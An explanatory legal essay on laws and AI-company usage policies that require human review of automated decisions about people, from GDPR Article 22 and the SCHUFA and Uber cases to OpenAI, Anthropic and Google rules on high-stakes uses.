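This line of law began with a French statute of 1978. It was strictest with courts, which could not base an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile at all. The 1995 EU directive applied only to decisions based on automated processing meant to evaluate something about a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, and its rule, Article 22 (*Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*), no longer mentions evaluation.

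That change matters in cases of mistaken identity. A program that merges the records of the two women called Ana Ferreira doesn't evaluate either woman's reliability. An agency might argue that Article 22 therefore doesn't apply, since the regulation's preamble still describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone. But the claimant has a good reply, because the article itself treats profiling as only one kind of automated processing, and a preamble can't override an article.

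Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three conditions are met, according to *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling on credit scores by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. One is that there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but the Court reads it broadly enough to include any act that affects someone legally or in a similarly serious way.

To be covered, the decision must also rest solely on automated processing, and a token human signature doesn't change that. Under joint guidance from Europe's data protection regulators, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch regulator took the same position in a March 2025 draft and added that reviewers must actually overrule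 the algorithm when a case calls for it.

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and the preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another decision the rule covers. It's less clear whether the nurse Ana Ferreira meets this test, because the merged record hasn't harmed her yet. She may have a stronger case under Article 5 of the same regulation, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and applies whether a clerk or a program made the mistake.

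Where all three conditions hold, the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody objects. This protects people who don't know the rule or don't know that a machine decided about them. PPC Land cites research by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects the prohibition with human dignity.

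The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision fully if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down measures to protect the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can explain her point of view, contest the decision and demand that someone at the organisation intervene. For decisions that a law authorises, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the legislature. The CJEU held, however, that these safeguards must include at least the same rights, along with sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors.

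The GDPR treats face recognition more strictly because it counts biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, along with data on health, religion and a few other subjects. A fully automated decision based on such data needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A bank therefore can't rely on its contract with a customer to justify using face recognition to lock her out of her account with no person involved.

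Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which bans solely automated decisions that harm someone unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

A woman known in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only passed information to its clients, who made the decisions.

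The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that an agency that calculates a consumer's credit score is itself taking the decision on a loan if the bank draws strongly on that score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

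The Court was worried that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank, which had, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A claimant in Ana Ferreira's position has the same problem when her bank closes her account because of a benefits agency's merger. By the same reasoning, a company that sells identity checks to landlords may be taking decisions about tenants if the landlords almost always follow its results, though the Court ruled only on a credit score.

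Under this test, the Court inferred the score's power from how rarely banks lent to people with low scores. But a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also rarely disagree with it. If a program is right 99 times in 100, an official who agrees with it 99 times in 100 may be examining every file or none. To tell which, a court would need to know what she looked at and whether she disagreed in the right cases.

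The ruling did not require SCHUFA to stop scoring people. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, says that the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court seriously doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. Even if its scoring were lawful, SCHUFA would have the additional duties that the GDPR imposes for automated decisions (Verfassungsblog, 2023). PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

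### The fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers from its platform. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had complained to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

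Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. A driver could temporarily lose access if the software suspected fraud. It looked for behavior such as taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to permanent removal.

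The authority found no human review because, in its view, no person had assessed the case when a driver lost access. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Losing access had a significant enough effect for Article 22 because a blocked driver couldn't earn anything through Uber. The authority also found that Uber hadn't adequately told drivers about the automated decisions.

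Uber denies much of this and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made such a suspension permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also said its policies included human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension.

Some of that is a dispute about facts, which the appeal may settle, and the rest is about timing. A right to dispute a suspension gives drivers review on appeal, but Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. Uber could fairly answer that waiting for a reviewer leaves a dishonest driver free to overcharge passengers in the meantime. That is a reason for short suspensions and quick reviews, but a poor reason for permanently removing someone over low ratings before a human has looked at the case, because a few days'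 delay would do passengers very little harm.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but the fine covers several years, temporary suspensions and the failure to inform drivers, and European regulators base fines on a company's turnover. PPC Land calculates that this one was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, while the maximum is 4%. Uber may never pay all of it. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled by authorities or courts or were still being challenged by companies.

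### The attempt to loosen Article 22

While the Dutch authority was finishing the Uber case, EU legislators were discussing whether to relax the rule behind it. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital regulation. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

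That change was smaller than it sounds, because the CJEU already treated the right as a prohibition with exceptions. The change to the contract exception mattered more. Under that exception, a company can currently automate a decision only if automation is necessary for the contract, which is hard to claim when an employee could decide just as well. The Commission's text would have let a company use the exception even if an employee could have made the decision. PPC Land comments that the analysis of Uber's conduct would then have been different. People would still have had a right to human intervention afterwards, so the proposal would have let many more companies replace human review before a decision takes effect with human review on appeal.

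The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly asked the legislators to clarify the new wording so that it would be "meaningful and legally sound". The EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* records their request.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, went further and dropped the change. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the Council's first compromise text deleted both the new Article 22 and the recital explaining it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* both list the GDPR changes the Council supports, and neither includes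 a change to Article 22.

The Council's position isn't yet law. In late October, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, after which Parliament, Council and Commission must negotiate a final text. Article 22 therefore remained in force in its original form in December 2026. The Commission's wording could return in those negotiations, but it would need support from the governments that removed it.

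The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, would also make it easier to use biometric data for one-to-one matching in identity checks, while urging organisations to prefer methods without biometrics where possible. EDRi fears that companies would come to treat face checks as the standard way to log in. The exemption would let a company use the data, but Article 22 as it stands would still require explicit consent or a suitable law before a failed face check could bar someone with no person involved.

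### Britain moves the human to the end

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions as long as it tells people about them, lets them give their side and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask. It no longer has to show a contractual need, a specific law or consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that a company can rely on its legitimate interests, a much wider ground than any that Article 22 allows. The law firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK, since the safeguards still apply.

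The stricter rule still applies to special categories of data, which include biometric data used for identification. A British employer can't normally leave a dismissal decision entirely to face recognition, though it may let software reject a job application.

The Act also defines when a decision is solely automated, while EU law leaves this to guidance. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A minister can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Those regulations could make the standard clear, but a future government could also use them to lower it without a new Act.

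In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says reviewers must take an active part and not just make a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they should weigh that recommendation and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. A clerk who can see only the record that the program merged would fail this test, however conscientious she is, because she can't consider the other file.

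Before the Act, it could matter a great deal whether HMRC's staff had really decided each Child Benefit suspension. Under the Act, HMRC could probably have let the software suspend every payment openly, provided it gave families the safeguards, because travel records aren't a special category of data. The Belfast mother who came home through Dublin would still have had the right to complain, and would have waited just as long for her money.

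### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is the rule that comes closest to giving people the final say over identity. Under it, nobody may act on an identification by certain biometric systems until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by searching a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. This includes a police search for a man in a security video. Passport gates are not covered, because the Act exempts systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The exemption reflects the lower risk of one-to-one matching compared with one-to-many matching.

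As worded, Article 14(5) applies to any "action or decision", not only arrests. In Perth, officers stopped people to check the camera's alerts. Under the article, two people would have to confirm the match before an officer approached anyone.

The passport officers in Sydney accepted 14% of the lookalikes they were shown. If two officers made their mistakes independently, both would accept a given lookalike only about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14). In practice the figure would be higher, because people tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, and both reviewers would know that the software had already reported a match. To make the second check more useful, legislators could require at least one reviewer to use evidence other than the photographs.

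EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. This exception is wide, because it covers the areas where officials most often search databases of faces and where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

Even then, a weaker rule in other articles of the Act bars the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of remote biometric identification. This resembles the ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, where an American judge objected to an arrest based on a match alone.

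The two-person rule will not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the omnibus package postponed it. The Society for Computers & Law says that part was adopted on 29 June 2026. The ban on police decisions based solely on live face recognition has applied since February 2025.

### Complaints to platforms

Large platforms remove far more posts than people could review beforehand, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms take down posts or suspend accounts automatically. The platform must then give reasons and say whether it used automated means, and the user has at least six months to complain. Article 20(6) requires human involvement only in decisions on these complaints. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise them, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Small companies are mostly exempt.

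"Under the supervision of" staff is a modest requirement. It could mean that an employee reads every complaint, or that she oversees a program that drafts the answers and personally checks those it flags as doubtful. A user can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, though that body's decision doesn't bind either side.

For copyright, Article 17(9) of the 2019 Copyright Directive requires platforms that share users' uploads to offer a complaints procedure, and decisions to block or remove an upload must be subject to human review. Rightsholders must justify their requests. The directive doesn't settle whether the reviewer has to be neutral, which matters because under YouTube's Content ID the claimant reviews a dispute first.

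In 2022 the CJEU rejected Poland's request to annul the directive's filtering rules, partly because of these safeguards. It also held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Later human review therefore doesn't excuse a platform that blocks lawful material wholesale.

Germany has filled in the details in a way that suits ownership disputes. Its statute presumes that some short extracts are lawful, and these normally stay online while the platform considers a complaint. A person must check an extract before a trusted rightsholder can have it blocked immediately. Impartial people must then decide the complaint, normally within a week, whereas a Content ID dispute can take much longer.

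### Where German officials may leave it to the machine

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate an official decision if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

An official has discretion when the law lets her choose what to do, such as whether to demand repayment from someone in hardship. She has a margin of judgement when she must apply a loose standard and courts will largely defer to her, as when she marks some examinations. If the law specifies which facts count and what result follows, a program may decide. Huq similarly argues that a human hearing adds little where a closed rule applies.

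The tax code similarly lets a tax office assess someone automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is that the taxpayer has written something in a free-text field on the return. Danish land registration works in much the same way. The general statute also requires authorities that use automatic systems to consider facts that a person reports and that the system would not have found.

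Under section 35a, whether a decision may be fully automated depends on the kind of judgement it needs, not on the size of the loss or the quality of the data. Whether two records belong to the same Ana Ferreira is a question of fact with no discretion in it, so a legislature could let a program decide it, even though the decision cost the claimant her income. She would then depend on the duty to consider what she reports, on whatever objection procedure her state provides, and on the courts. Since *SCHUFA*, the law that authorises the program would also have to give her a right to human intervention.

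A legislature can instead let software make favourable decisions but require a person to consider unfavourable ones. In the EU's travel authorisation system, software may approve an application that raises no flags, but a person has to consider a refusal. Applicants rarely contest approvals, so human review goes to the cases where a mistake would hurt them.

### Due process and state law in America

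The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. People who object to a government decision rely mainly on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which applies when the government takes away someone's liberty or property, including benefits they are legally entitled to. The guarantee doesn't apply to private landlords or banks.

Six years after ruling for John Kelly, the Supreme Court decided that people on disability benefits, unlike people on welfare, had no right to a hearing before their payments stopped. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. George Eldridge lost because the Court thought disability decisions rested mostly on medical reports, which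 a hearing would seldom improve, and that disabled workers were not always as poor as people on welfare.

In the Ferreira case, the test favours a check before the merger, because the claimant could lose her home, a match on name and birth date is quite likely to be wrong, and opening two files takes a few minutes. But the test concerns notice and a chance to answer. Neither ruling addresses whether the decision-maker has to be human, so an agency might one day argue that a conversation with a sufficiently accurate program is a hearing.

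Courts have already applied these principles to software. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed people accused of fraud by Michigan's MiDAS system to pursue claims against officials for taking their property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. The fault lay in the missing procedure, which an employee sending the same accusations by hand could also have omitted.

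Some states regulate how businesses automate decisions. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. Companies must tell people before using it and generally let them opt out, but a company may replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision. Companies already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

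The regulations also define how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rules. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions come close to defining meaningful review, but they omit time, so a reviewer with 400 cases a day could technically meet them all.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was broader. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in an important decision, so a company couldn't avoid it just by having a person sign off on the decision. After an adverse decision, the person affected could correct wrong data about herself and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The right to correct data would help a victim of a false match more than a second review of the same file. Legislators postponed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026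 after businesses objected, and a claimant should check its current text before relying on it.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it covers | When a person enters |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision; under an exception, afterwards if the person asks |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kinds of decision | Afterwards if the person asks; normally before, if the decision uses biometric or other special category data |
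| AI Act, Article 14(5), from 2 December 2027 | One-to-many biometric identification at a distance | Two people, before anyone acts; states can lift this for police, borders, migration and asylum |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Complaints about removed posts and suspended accounts | After a complaint, as supervisor |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Blocked or removed uploads | After the uploader complains |
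| Germany, section 35a | Official decisions without discretion or a margin of judgement, where a law allows automation | Afterwards, through an objection or a court |
| US due process | Government decisions that take away liberty or property | At a hearing, before or after the loss depending on the *Mathews* test; no ruling cited here settles whether the decision-maker must be human |
| California privacy regulations | Important business decisions taken without real human involvement | Before, if the person opts out; or afterwards on appeal, if the business chooses that route |
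| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Important decisions in which an AI system is a substantial factor | Afterwards on appeal, if technically feasible |

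## What do AI companies' own rules forbid?

An AI company's usage policy is the part of its contract that sets out what customers may not do with its models. The policies of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google all restrict automated decisions about people. Because these policies are contract terms, they apply even where the law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, as in the United States.

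But these policies bind only the people who use the companies' models. Content ID, Michigan's MiDAS and Denmark's land registration program are all older than today's language models, so the policies would not have applied to them. Denmark still sends a deed to a caseworker if it contains free text, which language models can read. The policies will matter more if agencies start giving such work to these models.

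### OpenAI: from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* of 29 October 2025 prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The full text, which the legal information site Practice Source reprinted, listed 13 areas, including housing, migration and essential government services. But OpenAI didn't define a high-stakes decision, so if an agency's model had merged the records of the two Ana Ferreiras, the agency could have argued that it was only tidying a database and hadn't decided anything about either woman.

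That argument is much weaker under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026. The ban now covers "high-stakes actions", including transactions, submissions and any other step with a material effect on someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. This suits AI agents, which can file a form or send a payment themselves. OpenAI now gives the areas as examples instead of a complete list. They include housing, education, employment, insurance, migration, finance and credit, legal and medical matters, essential government services, critical infrastructure, safety components of products, and a combined entry for national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

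The policy still doesn't specify what human review involves or when it must happen. The natural reading is that a person must look at each action before it takes effect. But the wording doesn't clearly prevent a customer from claiming to have human review because anyone who objects gets a hearing afterwards.

OpenAI bans some uses of biometric data whether or not a person reviews the results. Customers may never use its services to build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, to identify people in public spaces remotely and in real time, or to classify people by their biometric data. Under these terms, police in Perth could not run their camera vans on an OpenAI model, even though officers check every alert in person. A passport gate would probably be allowed, because it only checks travellers who present themselves.

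These rules have exceptions. OpenAI can exempt particular partners based on who they are, what they plan to do and which safeguards they have. The company doesn't list which restrictions it would lift, so even a rule that includes the word "never" may be negotiable. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* adds that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply.

OpenAI has separate principles for national security and law enforcement customers, with stricter requirements for human review. It won't support systems that make or automatically trigger decisions with direct consequences for an identifiable person's liberty or legal status, or that deny someone essential services. Human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". OpenAI says it can fail when reviewers defer to the system, have too little time to assess its output, or can't intervene. A pensions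 office would benefit from the same standard, but the general policy that applies to it requires only "human review".

OpenAI's consumer terms set a stricter rule for ordinary ChatGPT users, forbidding them to use the model's output about a person for any purpose that could affect that person legally or materially, such as a credit or housing decision. A caseworker who pastes two claimants' records into her own ChatGPT account and asks whether both belong to the same woman breaks this rule, even if she checks the answer carefully. Her agency could do this under a business contract, which has different terms.

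### Anthropic's qualified person

Anthropic announced its current rules on 8 October 2026, and they took effect on 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same date in the policy.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes the reviewer in much more detail than OpenAI's. When Claude makes a recommendation in one of 11 high-risk areas, a qualified person must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the recommendation. She remains responsible for whether the result is accurate and appropriate.

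A clerk who can only choose "merge" or "cancel" fails this test, because she can stop the recommendation but can't change it. The temporary staff on HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions might fail it too, since HMRC considered the payroll check too difficult for them. But a well-trained official with 400 files a day could arguably pass, because Anthropic sets no minimum review time. It also doesn't require her to have evidence that the model lacked, although such evidence seems to help reviewers most.

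Several of the 11 areas relate closely to identity, property and public facts. One covers eligibility for public benefits, including their suspension and termination. Another covers immigration, asylum and citizenship status, as well as the outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitral matters. The housing area includes starting an eviction or foreclosure.

Anthropic has changed the scope of the requirement twice in 14 months and described both changes as clarifications. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied it to decisions about an individual as well as to advice for the public. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited it to "consumer-facing" output from 15 September 2025, excluding dealings between businesses. But the clause, as it appears in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, still referred to decisions directly affecting individuals. It was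 therefore unclear whether a benefits office needed a reviewer if it used Claude internally and sent the claimant only a letter.

The current requirement applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company as saying it wanted "to clarify our requirements for high-risk use cases", but the change makes a real difference to some customers. A company that scores consumers for banks seemed to be exempt under the 2025 wording because it deals with other businesses. The current policy expressly includes credit scores that lenders use in their decisions, much as the CJEU's ruling on SCHUFA brought such scores under Article 22.

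Anthropic's list of high-risk uses included automatically published journalism in 2024, but the current list does not. A company could therefore let Claude write and correct a whole encyclopedia, as Grok does for Grokipedia, without employing an editor, provided the company followed Anthropic's separate rules on misleading content.

### Fixed rules and good news

Anthropic doesn't require a reviewer when Claude only applies a fixed rule, formula or algorithm and exercises no judgement about the individual. Germany uses a similar distinction for official decisions but, unlike Anthropic, also requires authorities to consider facts that a person reports and that the system would have missed.

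The exclusion works well for arithmetic. If a benefit pays a set amount per child, a reviewer adds nothing by multiplying the numbers again. But applying a rule that involves no judgement can still get who somebody is wrong. "Merge any two records with the same name and date of birth" is a fixed rule, and it would combine the records of the two Ana Ferreiras. "Stop the pension of anyone listed as dead in the register" is another. If Claude applied either rule, the exclusion would seem to mean that no qualified person had to look at the case.

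Anthropic also lets customers skip the review for four kinds of decision that are wholly favourable to the person concerned, if the law allows it:

- paying an insurance claim;
- agreeing to cover treatment that a doctor or other clinician has ordered;
- accepting someone into a healthcare program;
- awarding a state benefit or public service, or letting one carry on.

A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't count as wholly favourable.

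This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time. When HMRC automatically reinstated Child Benefit payments after a payroll check, it made the kind of decision that Anthropic would let Claude make alone. A family whose payments were stopped by mistake gains nothing from waiting for an official to approve restoring them.

The exemption is riskier when the person's identity is in doubt. Paying an insurance claim favours whoever receives the money, but if Claude has confused the recipient with another policyholder, the rightful claimant may find his case already closed. The exemption's list has only four items, and approving a mortgage and granting citizenship aren't among them, so a qualified person has to review those decisions even when the answer is yes.

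### Police and government customers

Anthropic doesn't accept human review as a sufficient safeguard for police work. Customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, such as whom to investigate, arrest or detain. They also may not use it to track people without their consent, which includes face recognition. Detective Kilmer, who allegedly relied on a face match alone, would have broken this rule even if he had corroborated the match. OpenAI instead allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

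Anthropic can contractually relax its restrictions for certain government customers to fit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. This matters a great deal for identity and public records, because governments run most of the offices that keep them. A citizen can't tell from the published policy whether her benefits agency has to follow that version.

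### Google's "human supervision"

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions made "without human supervision" that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains, such as housing, finance, legal matters and social welfare. Google may make exceptions, including where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

Google adopted this wording on 17 December 2024. The earlier text listed automated decisions in such fields among the prohibited uses, so it looked like a complete ban. Google said at the time that it had always required human supervision and was only clarifying the policy. If so, customers who took the old text literally avoided uses that Google would have allowed.

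"Supervision" is a looser word than "review". A manager can supervise a program by watching a dashboard and checking a few cases each week, without opening most of the files. Google doesn't say whether that is enough.

Limiting the rule to detrimental decisions helps with applications, because a program can send every refusal to a person and let the approvals through. It doesn't help with identity errors, because merging two records is harmful only if they belong to different people, and the program has already classified them as the same person's. An agency that follows the rule in good faith will still miss these errors unless a person supervises every merger.

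### Four decisions under three policies

The table below covers cases where a government office uses each company's model under that company's published policy and lets the model act with no person involved.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two identity records | Needs human review if the merger affects benefits or other rights | Unclear; stopping a benefit needs a reviewer, but the merger itself may not | Needs supervision if the merger harms someone |
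| Registering a land transfer | Needs human review | Probably exempt if the model only checks fixed requirements; otherwise unclear | Unclear, since an ordinary sale harms nobody |
| Marking someone dead | Probably needs human review | No entry for death records | Needs supervision if the person is alive and loses out |
| Rejecting a citizenship claim | Needs human review | Needs a qualified reviewer | Almost certainly needs supervision, though migration isn't among the examples |

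Whether Anthropic's policy covers the merger depends on whether the decision to end the claimant's benefit begins with it. The policy excludes internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. The benefits agency could call the merger internal analysis and have a caseworker review only the termination. The caseworker would again apply the income rule correctly, but to another woman's salary. If the merger stops the payment automatically, Anthropic could fairly object that the two steps are one decision. The nurse receives no benefit, so the policy's entry on public benefits doesn't protect her.

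OpenAI's wording is the strictest for land, because registering a new owner is plainly a transaction that affects someone's rights. A registry that wanted to use an OpenAI model to automate as much as Denmark's does would need an exception. The rule would arguably apply even to removing a paid-off mortgage, where a mistake usually does little damage. It also applies to private firms. An AI agent that files a deed for a buyer's lawyer makes a "submission", so someone at the firm would have to check it first.

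The housing entry in Anthropic's policy covers applications to rent or buy, but not the registration that follows a purchase. An application to a land registry might count as an "administrative matter", though Anthropic lists that phrase under legal status and adjudication, which suggests it refers to disputes. The policy is clearer about disputes. If an English registrar had to decide whether leaving a mistake on the register would be unjust, a recommendation from Claude would need a qualified reviewer.

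The largest gap appears when two offices share the work. Suppose that a population registry uses Claude to match death notices with residents, and Claude wrongly marks a man like Dhuli Chand as dead. Anthropic's list has no entry for death records, and the only kinds of legal status it mentions are immigration, asylum and citizenship. The pension office then stops payments to everyone the registry has marked as dead. Stopping a pension is on the list, but the office is applying a fixed rule, so its decision appears to fall within the exclusion. He loses his pension without either office having had to employ a reviewer.

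OpenAI's policy handles this better because whether it applies depends on the effect of a step, not on the kind of office that takes it. The registry's entry has a material effect on the man's access to his pension, even though another office pays it. Not knowing who relies on its records would be a poor excuse for the registry, because a death entry is so likely to stop somebody's income.

Citizenship is the easiest of the four, since all three policies seem to cover a rejection. Voter rolls are a little more complicated, because the same list could be allowed under the contract for one purpose and forbidden for another. If a state used Claude to decide which voters were not citizens, a qualified person would have to review the results. But when Texas referred some of its flagged voters for investigation, that was law enforcement, and Anthropic would not let Claude even suggest names for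 that purpose.

### What a company can see

Anthropic's safeguards team monitors how people use its products and can warn customers and slow or end their access. OpenAI also monitors use and can withdraw access. Neither company can see what a customer does with the model's answer. If a registry sends Claude two records and asks whether they describe one person, the request looks the same whether a trained official reads the answer or a script immediately merges the records.

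An AI agent that edits the database itself leaves better evidence, because the instruction to make the change comes from the model. Even then, the customer's software can send the model a false message that an official approved the change. OpenAI also accepts that it may have limited visibility into some highly sensitive government work, and wants officials with the proper authority to oversee it.

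Companies can more easily catch violations that are visible in the text than the absence of a human reviewer, which is not visible there. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that Anthropic blocked four accounts belonging to staff and contractors of Russian state media, who had used Claude to prepare material for outlets such as RT. The nature of that work was apparent from their requests.

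OpenAI's changelog shows that it once used a more suitable check, requiring developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. OpenAI ended the wait in October 2022 and stopped requiring registration two weeks later, relying on monitoring instead. A reviewer can at least ask, before launch, who will check the application's output and what that person can change. Reviewing every application would be hard now that so many people build on these models, but OpenAI has restored advance approval for national security and law enforcement, and could do the same for systems that update official records.

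The people harmed by a violation are best placed to report it, but the policies give them little help. Anthropic requires its customers to tell anyone subject to a high-risk decision that AI helped to produce it. OpenAI's and Google's usage policies contain no equivalent duty. But even Anthropic's customers don't have to name Claude or Anthropic. A pensioner may therefore learn that AI was involved in the decision to stop his pension, but not which company's rules the pension office has broken.

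The pensioner would gain little from knowing, because none of the three policies gives him a right to challenge the decision. OpenAI offers an appeal to users who think it has enforced its policy wrongly, but that would help the pension office, not him. Cutting off the office's access wouldn't restore his pension and might delay everyone else's.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. Some developers attach conditions, as Meta did in the licence for its Llama models, but others attach almost none. Mistral, a French company, released its first model in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for, and OpenAI used the same licence for two open-weight models in 2025. Offices that hold population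 registers or face databases have a good reason to choose open-weight models, because they can keep the records on their own machines. These offices may therefore be among the customers least constrained by usage policies.

### Should a supplier set the limits?

A company may know its model's weaknesses better than a legislature does, and it can act much faster. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 updates since February 2021, while the EU took more than two decades to replace its 1995 directive on data protection. Contract terms can also protect people where the law has weakened. Under the UK's 2025 Act, an agency can probably let software suspend a family's benefit and offer human review afterwards. If the agency used Claude under Anthropic's published terms, and the model made any judgement about the family, a qualified person would have to review the suspension before it took effect.

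Companies can remove protections as quickly as they add them, however, and they don't have to consult the people affected, such as pensioners. OpenAI gave about a month's notice of its latest changes. Marks & Clerk welcome Anthropic's rules as a positive step but ask whether contract terms are enough, or whether governments need to regulate and enforce such limits.

OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than a small group of private actors, and points out that nobody elected it. It still sets limits for its government customers. These positions are compatible, because a supplier can decline to take part in something without claiming the right to forbid it. They are harder to reconcile if only a few companies sell models good enough for the work, since a refusal by all of them would have much the same effect as a legal ban.

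Governments can also press companies to loosen their rules. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026). That dispute did not concern pensions or land, but a benefits ministry could use its buying power similarly, or ask for a tailored contract. A supplier that refuses may lose a large customer, and the people whom the clause protects have no part in the negotiations.

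A legislature could copy the qualified-person rule into law. A claimant could then enforce it herself, whichever AI model the agency used.

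## How can a person's final say be made real?

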